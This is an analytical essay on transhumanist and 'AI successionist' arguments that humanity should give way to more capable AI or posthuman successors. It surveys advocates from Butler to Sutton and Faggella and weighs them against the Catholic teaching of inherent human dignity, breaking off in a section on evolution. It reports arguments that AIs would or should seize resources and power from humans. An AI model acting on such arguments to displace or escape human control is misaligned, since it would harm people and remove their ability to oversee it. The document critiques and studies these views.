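# Should humanity give way to more capable successors? The transhumanist arguments and the Catholic reply from human dignity

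## The claim, the reply and the terms they use

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome the biological limits of the human condition, including ageing and death. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay, and an organised movement formed around it in California in the 1980s. Most transhumanists want human beings to have longer lives, better health and stronger minds. Some transhumanists and some AI researchers go further and regard humanity as a stage on the way to more capable beings. They expect humans to lose any contest for resources with those beings, and think people should accept or even welcome this outcome. The Roman Catholic Church answers that every human being has an unearned, God-given worth that no superior ability can cancel.

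Both positions reached a wide audience within one week of May 2026. Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on AI and the human person. Three days later, Vox published *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), which described an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor".

### The argument in five steps

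A successor, in this debate, is a being or population, artificial or radically altered, that would take over humanity's place as the most capable agent on Earth. Supersession is the replacement of humanity by successors, whether by force, by competition or by consent. Advocates differ in what they stress, but the full case for supersession has five steps:

1. Humanity is one stage in a longer development.
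2. People can make, or become, beings more capable than today's humans.
3. In a contest for resources, the more capable beings would win.
4. The existence of those beings would be worth at least as much as ours.
5. Humans should therefore accept the change, or help it along.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims of fact, and evidence from fossils, engineering results and models of competition can count for or against them. Step 4 is a claim about value. An engineer could measure how much faster a machine reasons than a person and still not know whether the machine's existence matters, because that depends on what makes any existence matter. Step 5 is a prescription, a claim about what people ought to do.

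The steps in the argument for succession do not each follow from the one before. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, the computer scientist Richard Sutton moves from a factual claim to a prescription in one sentence when he writes that one can view AI as the inevitable next step for the universe, "in which case it should be embraced". Inevitability is a poor reason to embrace it. If succession will come whatever anyone does, helping it is as pointless as resisting it. If human choices can hasten or stop it, then it is not inevitable, and the choice needs some other justification. At most, inevitability is a reason to accept succession calmly, as a sensible person might accept old age.

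The claim about value is also not enough to support the prescription. If successors were worth exactly as much as humans, replacing humans with them would make the world no better and might kill billions of people. An advocate has to add that successors would be worth more or would be far more numerous, that they and humans could not share the available resources, and that people ought to bring about the greatest total value even if they cease to exist as a result.

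The argument for that duty comes from utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. *Eigenism* (2026), a paper on ethics for a society of humans and AIs, sets out the reasoning. A human life takes many resources to sustain, and it is fragile and prone to suffering. If the same resources could support many contented digital minds, replacing humans would increase total welfare, even if no single digital mind were worth more than a human being. The paper presents this as a temptation and proposes instead to count wellbeing as morally important only when it is connected to a community.

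AI successionism is the view that artificial intelligences should succeed humanity, or that nobody should resist this. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Émile P. Torres, 2026) quotes Vox's definition of its adherents as people who consider AI humanity's "rightful heir", think it could become morally superior, and would hand over the world to it even if humans then died out. The view does not require humans to lose a contest for resources, since a handover needs only consent. Conversely, a person who expects humans to lose that contest, and who thinks the winners' existence would be worth nothing, has an excellent reason to stop anyone from building them.

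People do hold some of the steps and reject others. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, breaks speakers' arguments into chains of premises. One speaker treats AI development as an extension of life's drive against entropy, a version of the claim that humanity is a stage, yet concludes that AI and biological life can coexist. The study classes the wider dispute over AI as protector or successor as a disagreement about both forecasts and evaluations. David Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, sees no scientific or engineering reason why humans must always stay ahead of machines. Shapiro once believed in replacement but now rejects it. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) puts the appeal of the final step most bluntly, "Let the better intelligence win", and answers that humans should not abdicate their responsibilities.

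### Predicting, approving and prescribing

Someone who predicts supersession thinks it will probably happen. Someone who approves of it thinks it would be good. Someone who prescribes it thinks people ought to bring it about, or at least ought not to resist it.

*Handing over humanity* (Ruxandra Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He expected humanity to be permanently disempowered under an AI that he hoped would be benevolent. He told Teslo this was "not my preferred outcome", though much better than everyone dying. He was predicting supersession without approving of it, and he did not mean extinction, since people would live on in a world they no longer ran. Teslo's impression after three weeks in San Francisco was that such thinking is common there.

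Sutton separated his claims about succession more clearly in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel than in the abstract. He first argued that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable, then separately encouraged people to think well of it, and later added that any change should be voluntary. Someone can therefore approve of humanity being superseded and still deny that anyone may impose it.

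Writers who distrust the idea often group the three attitudes together. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how such ideas spread, describes ideologies that present the replacement of humanity as some mixture of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". "Inevitable" is a prediction, "desirable" expresses approval, and "heroic" comes close to a prescription because it praises whoever brings the replacement about. According to the essay, people find AI progress and its risks painful to think about, and believing in a worthy successor relieves the pain. This may well explain why some people adopt the view, but it does not settle whether the view is true, since people can find comfort in true beliefs too.

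### Enhancement, self-transformation and replacement

The word "transhumanist" covers people who want very different changes. Enhancement gives living people greater capacities without changing who they are. In gradual self-transformation, people or their descendants alter themselves until they are no longer human in any ordinary sense, perhaps by merging with machines or by transferring their minds to computers (uploading). In replacement, a different population, built from scratch, takes humanity's place.

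Transhumanism mainly aims at enhancement. The Transhumanist FAQ, quoted in the National Catholic Register's *CNA Explains*, speaks of "fundamentally improving the human condition", above all by eliminating ageing and enhancing intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. That aim does not require humanity to give way to successors, and the Catholic side does not reject all of it. The same article supports gene therapy for sickle cell anaemia, praises brain implants that restore autonomy to paralysed patients, and allows that safe improvements in cognition "can contribute to a good life if used wisely". It objects to screening embryos for desirable traits and to any idea that a fitter body or mind makes a life worth more. Some Christians call themselves transhumanists. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a Christian transhumanist response to the encyclical, agrees with the pope that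 AI should serve human flourishing.

Self-transformation is harder to classify. In 2017 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that humans could be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or could work out how to merge with it. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software.) According to the passages in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile article, Altman's reason for merging was a version of the contest, in which two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict and so had better become one team. An AI successionist might conclude from the same forecast that humans should step aside.

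Whether a merger of this kind counts as survival depends on what a person is. If an uploaded mind is the same person, a world of uploads would still be humanity in a different form. The Register's article argues instead that uploading could at best produce a copy of data about someone who has died. On that view, uploads would replace humanity, even if the change happened gently.

Torres instead distinguishes creating or becoming a posthuman species from letting that species replace humanity. A person who accepts the new species but rejects the replacement holds what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres thinks this view is wholly implausible because posthumans would have no reason to keep a useless species that uses up finite resources. Although Torres fiercely opposes supersession, this argument relies on the same resource contest as step 3 and is only as strong as the evidence for that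 contest.

Torres also applies the term "pro-extinctionist" too broadly. The essay counts Dario Amodei, who leads the AI company Anthropic, among its examples, although Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never publicly say that humanity should die out. A forecast that someone's plans will end in extinction is not evidence that they want extinction.

### The Catholic reply

The Catholic reply, in short, is that human worth comes from God, is equal in everyone, and does not depend on ability. It is based on Genesis 1:26–27, in which God makes human beings in his image. Theologians call this teaching *imago Dei*, Latin for "image of God". The Church derives from it the idea of inherent dignity, the worth a being has because of what it is, regardless of what it can do.

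Church documents call this ontological dignity, and in his encyclical Leo XIV distinguishes it from three other kinds of dignity. Moral dignity lies in how a person chooses and acts. Social dignity concerns living conditions and the respect that others show, and existential dignity is a person's sense of their own worth. These three can rise and fall, but a man who behaves vilely, lives in squalor and despises himself still has the same ontological dignity he was born with. Leo calls it "a gift that precedes and transcends each person". *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), by the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, likewise traces dignity to a free gift that nobody constructed or acquired.

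The argument from dignity is compatible with the claim that people can make more capable beings. Pope Leo grants that AI systems often surpass human intelligence in speed and computational capacity. He adds that they have no body, feel neither joy nor pain and lack a conscience, but the argument does not depend on this. If a machine began to feel joy, human beings would be worth just as much as before, because on the Catholic account their worth never rested on being the only creatures that feel, or the best at anything.

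The reply is therefore strongest against the final step. It does not by itself prove that a successor would be worth less than a human being, because a defender of step 4 could grant inherent dignity to every human and claim the same for the successor. The prescription would still fail on Catholic premises, since a worth that nobody can take away is not something to trade for equal or greater worth elsewhere.

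Advocates of successors can accuse anyone who prefers humans of speciesism, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. Tomer Persico, in Persuasion's *What the Pope Is Telling Us*, argues that this accusation works only against people who have already conceded that humans and machines can be ranked on a single scale of worth. Persico adds that secular humanists who base dignity on reason have conceded this, so on their view the more intelligent machine has the stronger claim.

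Both points overlook an alternative. Someone can object to speciesism because equal interests deserve equal weight, without ranking anyone by intelligence. And a secular humanist can hold that everyone whose reason exceeds some threshold has full and equal worth, so a brilliant machine would have no more worth than an ordinary adult. Still, Persico identifies the assumption the Church most wants to deny, that worth comes in degrees and depends on ability.

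### Two meanings of posthumanism

Posthumanism can mean the hope for beings beyond the human. The term also refers to work in philosophy and literary theory, since the late 1970s, that criticizes the idea that humans are distinct and central. A scholar in that tradition may write about animals, ecosystems and cyborgs without wanting humans to be replaced.

Church texts do not always distinguish the two senses. The International Theological Commission defines posthumanism "in the strict sense" in terms close to the academic criticism, as doubt that there is a human form worth preserving and belief that the boundary between humans and machines is fluid. It contrasts this with transhumanism, which it considers human-centred and naive about progress, but admits that the definitions are still somewhat unsettled. Leo's description covers both senses, since his posthumanists challenge the central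 place of humans and, in the more radical forms, also look forward to a new evolutionary stage. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández (2026), speaking on the day the encyclical appeared, said more precisely that only "some forms" of posthumanism go so far as to suggest replacing humanity.

### Which kinds of support bear on which step

Evolutionary history is relevant to the claim that humanity is a stage. It can show that our species had ancestors and that species disappear, but not that anyone should help bring about the next one. The record of AI and biotechnology is relevant to whether people can make more capable beings. Biological and economic models are relevant to the contest over resources because they give conditions under which one competitor displaces another. Whether those conditions would hold between humans and successors is a separate factual question.

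The Church offers a moral rule for that contest, not a rival forecast of who would win. This rule, the universal destination of goods, is the Catholic principle that the goods of the earth are meant for all people, so that everyone's need limits the right to property. It concerns what people may still claim if they are losing, beginning with subsistence, meaning the food, energy, land and other resources they need to stay alive.

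The claim that successors would be worth at least as much as humans needs a moral argument, including an account of what gives a being moral status, meaning that its interests or rights count for their own sake. The theology of the image of God provides such an account for people who accept its premises about God, and the philosophical case for inherent dignity is meant for people who do not. Both also bear on the prescription that humanity should give way, which raises the moral question of whether anyone may give up existing people for the sake of better ones.

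Church documents are good evidence of what the Church teaches, and advocates' own words are good evidence of whether they predict the change, approve of it or prescribe it. Neither can show that the view is correct. Surveys and experiments also cannot show that successors would be worth more than humans, however many people think so. They matter to step 5, though, because an advocate who wants the change to be voluntary has to know whether people would agree to it.

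## What advocates of a successor to humanity have written and said

The idea that machines might take humanity's place reached print less than four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life descending from the lever, the wedge and the pulley. Butler was a young sheep farmer who had obtained Darwin's book soon after reaching the colony. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the period, he had already published an anonymous dialogue for and against Darwin's theory, and he signed the letter "Cellarius".

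Butler asked what creature would follow man "in the supremacy of the earth" and answered that people were already building it. Machines, he argued, had developed far faster than any animal, and every year engineers made them better at regulating themselves. He predicted that humans would in time be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. They would not die out, because the machines would need humans to maintain and reproduce them, and they might be better off tame than wild. Butler also thought the machines would be morally better than humans, since they would be free of jealousy and greed.

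Butler predicted that machines would supersede humans without driving them extinct. He urged people to resist by waging a "war to the death" and destroying every machine. The letter is at least half a joke, and two years later he wrote another piece for the same paper that described machines as extra human limbs. Later advocates kept most of his premises but dropped his conclusion that people should destroy the machines.

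In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal expected people to settle space and to replace most of the body with machinery. He thought each change would encourage the other, since a mechanised human who needed little oxygen or water would be better suited to life off the Earth. He imagined brains living on in artificial casings, linked to one another, until individuals began to merge into larger minds.

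Bernal called the result "virtually a new species or several new species" and gave the scheme about an even chance of happening. He thought unaltered humans might keep the Earth, perhaps in a zoo so well managed that they never noticed it. Elsewhere in the book he foresaw the original human line dwindling away while a new kind of life preserved its spirit. He plainly found this exciting, though he admitted that the whole picture seemed hard to believe. But he did not tell anyone to make way, and he opened the book by warning that people confuse "the future of desire and the future of fate", meaning that they confuse approving of a future with predicting it.

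### Mind children and the artilect war

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast that machines would succeed humanity and recommended that they do so. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Culture had always depended on human bodies and brains to pass from one generation to the next. Moravec argued that once machines could maintain and improve themselves, culture could pass from machine to machine, and human biology would only slow it down.

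Moravec offered individuals a way to join humanity's successors. He described a robot surgeon that scans a patient's brain layer by layer, simulates each layer in a computer, checks with the conscious patient that nothing feels different, and then removes the tissue. At the end the skull is empty and the patient's mind runs on the computer. This counts as survival only if a person is a pattern of activity that could run on different hardware, which Moravec believed.

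In *Robot* (1999), Moravec wrote that he was less alarmed than many people because he considered future machines "our progeny", built "in our image and likeness". He thought they were humanity's best long-term hope, and he advised humans to give them every advantage and then "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He expected people to live comfortably for a while on taxes from automated companies, although he predicted that an open market would price humans out of existence.

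Moravec therefore predicted that humanity would give way to its successors, approved of this, and recommended it. His recommendation depends on comparing the successors to children, because parents commonly accept that their children will outlive them and inherit what they own. His phrase "image and likeness" echoes Genesis 1:26, the verse behind the Catholic account of human dignity, but he gives God's role as creator to human engineers.

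Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on building artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity would split and go to war over whether to build "artilects", his abbreviation of "artificial intellects", machines with godlike abilities. The "Cosmists" would regard building them as humanity's highest purpose, the "Terrans" would be ready to kill to prevent it, and some people would try to become artilects themselves. He expected the war to kill billions because the weapons of the late twenty-first century would be so powerful.

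De Garis admitted to being torn. He leaned towards the Cosmists and wrote of artilects with something like religious awe, yet he dreaded the succession and published the book partly as a warning, so that people would argue about the choice before it was too late. His forecast of a war conflicts with any claim that the change is bound to be smooth or consensual, since he assumed that a great many people would fight rather than give way.

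### Transhumanists who want better humans

Julian Huxley had something different in mind when he promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957. He defined it as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", by realising new possibilities of human nature through better health, education and social conditions as well as scientific discovery. He predicted a kind of existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking Man, an early human whose fossils come from China. He therefore already pictured humanity as a stage, but he expected the beings who reached the next stage to be human.

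Max More, a philosopher who led the Californian movement, went further in a 1990 essay. He advocated using science and technology to continue the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form". In *A Letter to Mother Nature* (1999), he thanked nature for its work on human beings, listed its faults, and announced that people would no longer put up with ageing and death. In the letter, the people who make the changes also benefit from them. He prescribed self-transformation for those who want it, which does not require anyone else to disappear.

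Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, similarly wants everyone to have the opportunity to become posthuman. He has also written at length about how machines might destroy humanity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagined an economy with astonishing technology but no conscious beings left to enjoy it. He called this a "Disneyland without children" and would consider such a successor to humanity a catastrophe.

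However, when Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002, he wrote of threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its potential. A conscious, flourishing successor would fit that description, so the definition does not by itself rule out a future without human beings.

Torres draws on material of this kind to argue more broadly that most people who hold the Silicon Valley worldview Torres opposes want posthumans to take over from biological humans. According to Torres, they differ from AI successionists only in wanting the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. This description fits some passages in Moravec and Bernal well, but it fits More and Huxley badly.

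### Page, Musk and effective accelerationism

Google co-founder Larry Page is said to have called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans against digital minds. The remark is the best-known statement in the debate, though Page never published it. The physicist Max Tegmark, a guest who heard the two men argue, described the exchange in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). According to Tegmark, Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. The Wall Street Journal retold the story in October 2025, and Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeated the Journal's account.

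Musk has told the story too, and his biographer Walter Isaacson printed a version. The accounts agree on the word and on the setting, a birthday party for Musk, but Isaacson dates the party to 2013 and Vox dates the exchange to 2015. Tegmark's wording is his own summary, written from memory, of a conversation over drinks. Musk has an interest in the story, because he gives Page's attitude as a reason he helped found OpenAI. Since two people who heard the exchange give much the same account, it is reasonable to believe that Page said something of the kind. If Tegmark's summary is accurate, Page approved of digital successors and opposed restraining them, but the summary does not establish that he would have accepted human extinction for their sake.

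Musk's own remarks have since changed. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this unfortunately looked more probable. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many people, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took this as a call for machines to replace humans. Musk does approve of spreading superintelligence in the post, but he does not say whether humans would also travel to the stars, stay at home or die out.

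Sam Altman has also given different impressions at different times. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* reports that he told The New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud. More recently he has written that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them". Altman could hold both views if uploading preserves the person. The Nation's article treats uploaded minds as an entirely new species, an assumption that makes his reassurance much weaker.

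Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Beff Jezos", gave the idea an organised following in 2022 with effective accelerationism, or e/acc. He starts from research by the physicist Jeremy England on how matter that absorbs energy can organise itself. He concludes that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more and more free energy (energy available to do work), and that people should help speed this process up. Verdon calls for faster AI development and does not mind whether the resulting beings are made of flesh. As Vox quotes him, the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". England's research describes how matter behaves, so it could at most support Verdon's physical premise, and he has to supply the goal himself.

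### Richard Sutton's argument

Sutton deserves more attention than most advocates because he states his premises openly and is prominent in the field. He shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for helping create reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reported in July that Sutton has a new company, Oak Lab, which hopes to create an AI agent that can run on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

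In 2023 Sutton recorded a talk on succession for a conference in Shanghai, and announced it by writing that people should "prepare for, but not fear" the change. He gave the argument in four steps in his 2025 interview with Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
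3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence, far beyond any person's ability.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans. According to *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he used the same four steps in a September 2025 speech in Shanghai, then urged his audience to embrace the outcome. He also blamed the fear of AI partly on people and organisations that benefit from it.

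The first step of Sutton's argument is meant to rule out a collective decision to stop, but it is too weak to do so. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without a world government or a shared view of how the world should be run. Giving up superintelligence would be much harder because the rewards for cheating would be greater, so the first step shows at most that a halt is unlikely. The fourth step is a general claim about competition, and Sutton offered no evidence for it in the interview.

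None of the four steps concerns the worth of the successors, so Sutton needs other reasons for welcoming them, and he gave Patel several. He said that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that AI would be the success of that effort. AI would also begin a new stage in the history of the universe, which Sutton divides into four: dust, stars, planets with life, and now designed entities. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas a designed intelligence could understand its own workings and change them at will.

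He added that humanity's record is poor, so people should be open to change, and that they should not feel entitled to a good future merely because they were here first. It seemed to him that people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by.

Patel replied that kinship is not enough, because people would worry about handing power to a generation of Nazis even though Nazis are human. He added that a bad present does not justify every change, and that someone who disliked the tsar in 1900 should still have asked what the Bolsheviks were offering. Sutton answered that most people have little control over atom bombs or nation states anyway. That is true, but it is a complaint about how few people hold power, and it gives everyone else no reason to be content with losing the little control they have. Patel then suggested giving AIs good values,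 as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to give, but he allowed that general principles might help and proposed that any change should be voluntary.

Sutton's four steps are hard to reconcile with the idea that succession is voluntary. If it will happen whatever people decide, those who would have refused have not volunteered for it. Sutton could reply that only the direction is inevitable and that people can still choose how it happens. But then someone has to protect the people who refuse from successors who, according to his fourth step, will hold the power.

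Sutton's 2023 talk in Toronto had a gentler emphasis. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he questioned whether the goals of AI should always match human goals, and asked who would have the authority to set them. He suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools, but not systems such as self-driving cars. He thought it would be unethical to keep powerful AIs as slaves, and that if humans held them down, they might eventually assert their place as successors. He drew a comparison with human society, where people with different goals manage to live together.

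That comparison works best among rough equals, who each have reason to fear a fight, but under Sutton's fourth step the parties are no longer equals. At the same event Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, said there were virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton replied that he wanted to avoid dominance altogether. Even if Agüera y Arcas is right about history, humans could lose their land, income and influence without anyone trying to exterminate them.

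Sutton predicts succession, approves of it, and asks people not to resist. He does not call for anyone's death, and much of what he describes is compatible with humans living on.

### Dan Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella, who runs an AI market-research firm, sets conditions for a successor, while Sutton sets hardly any. Faggella's essay *A Worthy Successor* defines one as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly prefer it, rather than humanity, to decide the future course of life. He thinks the purpose of building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever human minds can do) should be to create such a being. On his podcast, he asked a series of researchers which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future", as he puts it in *Joscha Bach*. Sutton's episode was titled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place".

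Faggella sets two main conditions for a worthy successor. It must be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system, so that its existence can contain joy or meaning. It must also be autopoietic, which in biology describes something that maintains and produces itself. Faggella uses the word more broadly, for a being that keeps expanding its own powers and discovering new kinds of value. A machine that turned the galaxy into paperclips without feeling anything would meet neither condition.

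At the 2025 symposium, Vox reported, Faggella explained the reasoning by comparing consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to carry it, and said a better torch may be possible. He also writes of "potentia", a word he takes from the philosopher Spinoza for the powers by which a being keeps itself in existence. Shapiro understands this as something like the spark of life, and attributes to Faggella the view that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside, which is a stronger prescription than Sutton's.

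Faggella's conditions make his proposal more cautious than his blunter remarks suggest, such as when he told the Wall Street Journal, using an expletive, that opposable thumbs would not be the home of all moral value for ever. There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so a person who took the first condition, that a successor be conscious, seriously could not yet certify any AI as worthy and would have reason to oppose a rushed handover. Faggella himself has supported international coordination on AI, partly because a race might produce an unworthy successor.

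In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists things that would make him more willing to accept AI successors. They include consciousness, which he thinks existing AIs may lack because they have nothing like the brain waves that seem to accompany it in humans. He also wants the successors to be clearly distinct individuals, since many copies of one model might be closer to a hive mind than to a nation. And he hopes they would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He points out that some of these would follow from almost any goal, since even a machine that cared only about paperclips would study physics, but others would not.

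Alexander and Faggella would each exclude some successors, but not the same ones. A single expanding mind might meet Faggella's conditions but fail Alexander's test of individuality. People can therefore agree that "a worthy successor" would be welcome and still disagree about which machine to build. Faggella's two conditions also concern only the successor, so a being could meet both and still treat the surviving humans appallingly.

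### How widespread the view is

Two pieces of journalism did the most to bring this view to public attention. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal ran an essay on the "cheerful apocalyptics", people in and around the AI industry who are untroubled by the prospect of AI replacing humans. It drew on Page's reported remark and on statements by Sutton and Faggella. In May 2026 Vox published Sigal Samuel's report on Faggella's symposium, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025.

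Samuel saw people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI there, along with staff of think tanks that help shape American AI policy. The organisers admitted her on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told her it would be all right if humans did not survive, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. A biologist preferred that humans merge with AI, though he expected only a select group of people to make it through. Others called themselves transhumanists, or posthumanists in the sense that they wanted descendants who go beyond the human.

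Samuel concludes that the view is no longer fringe and is becoming highly influential. Her report is good evidence that some people who build powerful AI hold it and will say so in private. A few such people in the right positions could affect what a company builds. But evidence of influence would have to connect the belief to a decision, such as leaving out a safeguard or drafting a policy. The guest list shows that adherents have access to such decisions, but not how they used that access.

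The symposium also cannot show what share of AI researchers favor a successor to humanity, because Faggella invited people who were likely to be interested. Attending did not imply agreement either. One speaker, Brad Carson, is a former member of Congress who wants AI to remain a tool, and Faggella told him that it was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Because the researcher at the bar is anonymous, other reporters cannot check whether he was speaking for a team, for himself or for effect.

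The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that humans will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". Vox lists him among the "tech heavyweights" who have become supporters, because he named e/acc thinkers among his patron saints. Someone can want AI to develop as fast as possible because he expects people to stay in charge of it, so a list of supporters can easily grow to include people who don't want AI to replace humanity.

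Other observers' impressions are compatible with Samuel's. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of the industry, told the Wall Street Journal that few people hold the belief but that they occupy influential positions. Shapiro describes a small but growing chorus. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026), Sun, a journalist who reports on San Francisco's subcultures, mentions belief in a worthy successor as one of several motives. The others include optimism about humanity, a conviction that technology will take its course regardless, and fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass". The lab employee who spoke to Teslo fits with those who think technology will take its course, since he was resigned to AI rule and did not want it.

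The number of people who hold this view also depends on how it is defined. If the definition covers only those who would accept human extinction for the sake of AI, there may be very few. If it also covers everyone who expects AI to take control, it would count many of the people who fear AI most. Torres would include those who hope to become posthuman themselves, which would add much of the transhumanist movement.

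### Why the idea might spread

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, tried to explain the idea's appeal in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He treats ideas as competing for human minds, as genes compete for survival, and thinks they often spread because they relieve a conflict between other beliefs. AI developers have an acute conflict of this kind. Most know the argument that much more powerful minds could escape human control, yet they are working to build such minds and want to think of themselves as good people.

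Kulveit adds further sources of strain. People find it sad to imagine machines making human achievements irrelevant, and dreadful to imagine extinction. They don't want to be on the wrong side of history, and the last few centuries have taught them that technology usually improves life. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves all these strains, because it lets people see AI developers as heroes, the future as good, and humanity's loss as an inheritance passed on to AI.

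Kulveit lists the existing ideas that successionism draws on: contempt for humanity, arguments against speciesism, claims about the direction of history, and the image of AIs as children, for which he quotes both Moravec and Sutton. He thinks AI systems now help spread some of these ideas, usually in softened forms such as talk of partnership between humans and machines, though he calls the overall effect unclear. He also says people relieve the strain less often through successionism than by telling themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for the good guys to build AI first.

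The theory predicts that the idea will appeal most to people closest to AI development, and that its appeal will grow as powerful AI approaches. Kulveit offers no measurements to test this. The theory is also more about why the idea is spreading now than about where it came from, since Butler and Bernal arrived at much of it without an AI laboratory to justify.

The theory also does not refute successionism, and Kulveit does not claim that it does. He believes the ideology is false and dangerous, but he sets aside the question of its truth in the main essay. A commenter objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. The objection is fair, since people who warn of catastrophe can also enjoy being heroes on the right side of history, and their warning might still be correct.

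Kulveit does answer some of the arguments directly in an appendix. He writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would likely come through force or trickery. A wiser and more capable humanity might one day choose to hand over to successors, he says, but that would be very different from losing control in a race. He also accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might someday be desirable, then treating it as support for the much bolder claim that the forms likely to arrive if nobody intervenes would be good. Faggella at least keeps the two claims apart, since most machines that people could build would fail his conditions.

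## Evolutionary history and the claim that humanity is a transitional stage

The claim that humanity is one stage in a longer development draws mostly on evolutionary biology, and part of it is beyond reasonable dispute. A typical mammal species survives for about a million years, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000. Our ancestors probably include *Homo erectus*, which appeared almost two million years ago with a much smaller brain. Nothing in biology suggests that the present form of our species is the last.

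The argument becomes stronger when advocates add culture to it. Genetic change takes many generations, because a useful variant spreads only as its carriers leave more descendants, whereas a new idea can spread within one lifetime. Farming, writing and medicine have transformed human life in about 10,000 years, while human bodies have changed rather little. Jenkins (2025) points out in *Transhumanism and Catholic Social Teaching* that about a quarter of prehistoric infants died in their first year, and argues that people have been raising the baseline of human existence for as long as they have had technology. If people can now edit their own genes and build thinking machines, the next stage might arrive within decades, and advocates ask why the process that led from *Homo erectus* to us should stop here.

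Julian Huxley makes the same argument in his comparison with Peking Man. In the passage, quoted in Metanexus' *Engaging Transhumanism*, he then promises that the human species "will at last be consciously fulfilling its real destiny". The claim that humanity has a destiny goes well beyond the fossil evidence. Someone could accept that humanity will change but deny that it is heading anywhere in particular, or accept that it is heading towards greater capability but deny that this would be an improvement.

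### Will humanity change?

If humanity survives long enough, it will almost certainly continue to evolve. Natural selection still acts on people. Within the last 10,000 years, for example, several herding populations evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. But a species can change without producing a successor. A lineage may change gradually, split into several species or die out, and the great majority of species that ever lived are extinct. Palaeontologists can call a species transitional only in retrospect, once they know what descended from it, and a species that left no descendants was not transitional.

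Intelligent machines would also be a biologically strange next stage, since they would inherit none of our genes. Moravec answered that they would inherit human culture. That may be a good reason to regard them as offspring, but it doesn't depend on the fossil record. The speed of cultural change also only partly supports the advocates' case, because people have so far changed their way of life enormously without anything replacing them. A baby born 10,000 years ago and adopted by a family today would presumably grow up to be an ordinary modern person.

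### Does evolution climb?

Darwin's theory describes evolution as a branching tree. The familiar row of figures, from a stooping ape to an upright man, wrongly suggests a ladder. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated some six or seven million years ago and both have been evolving since, so chimpanzees are not an earlier version of humans. For most of the last two million years, several human species lived at the same time. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours. *Homo floresiensis*, on the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's and survived until roughly 50,000 years ago, long after species with much larger brains had appeared.

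Jenkins is unusually open about treating human evolution as a ladder. He writes that *Homo heidelbergensis*, which he takes to be our most recent ancestor, was less human than we are and more human than *Homo erectus*. He infers that our descendants in 100,000 years "will be more human simply due to evolution". His evidence is the growth of the frontal cortex, which he treats as the seat of reasoning.

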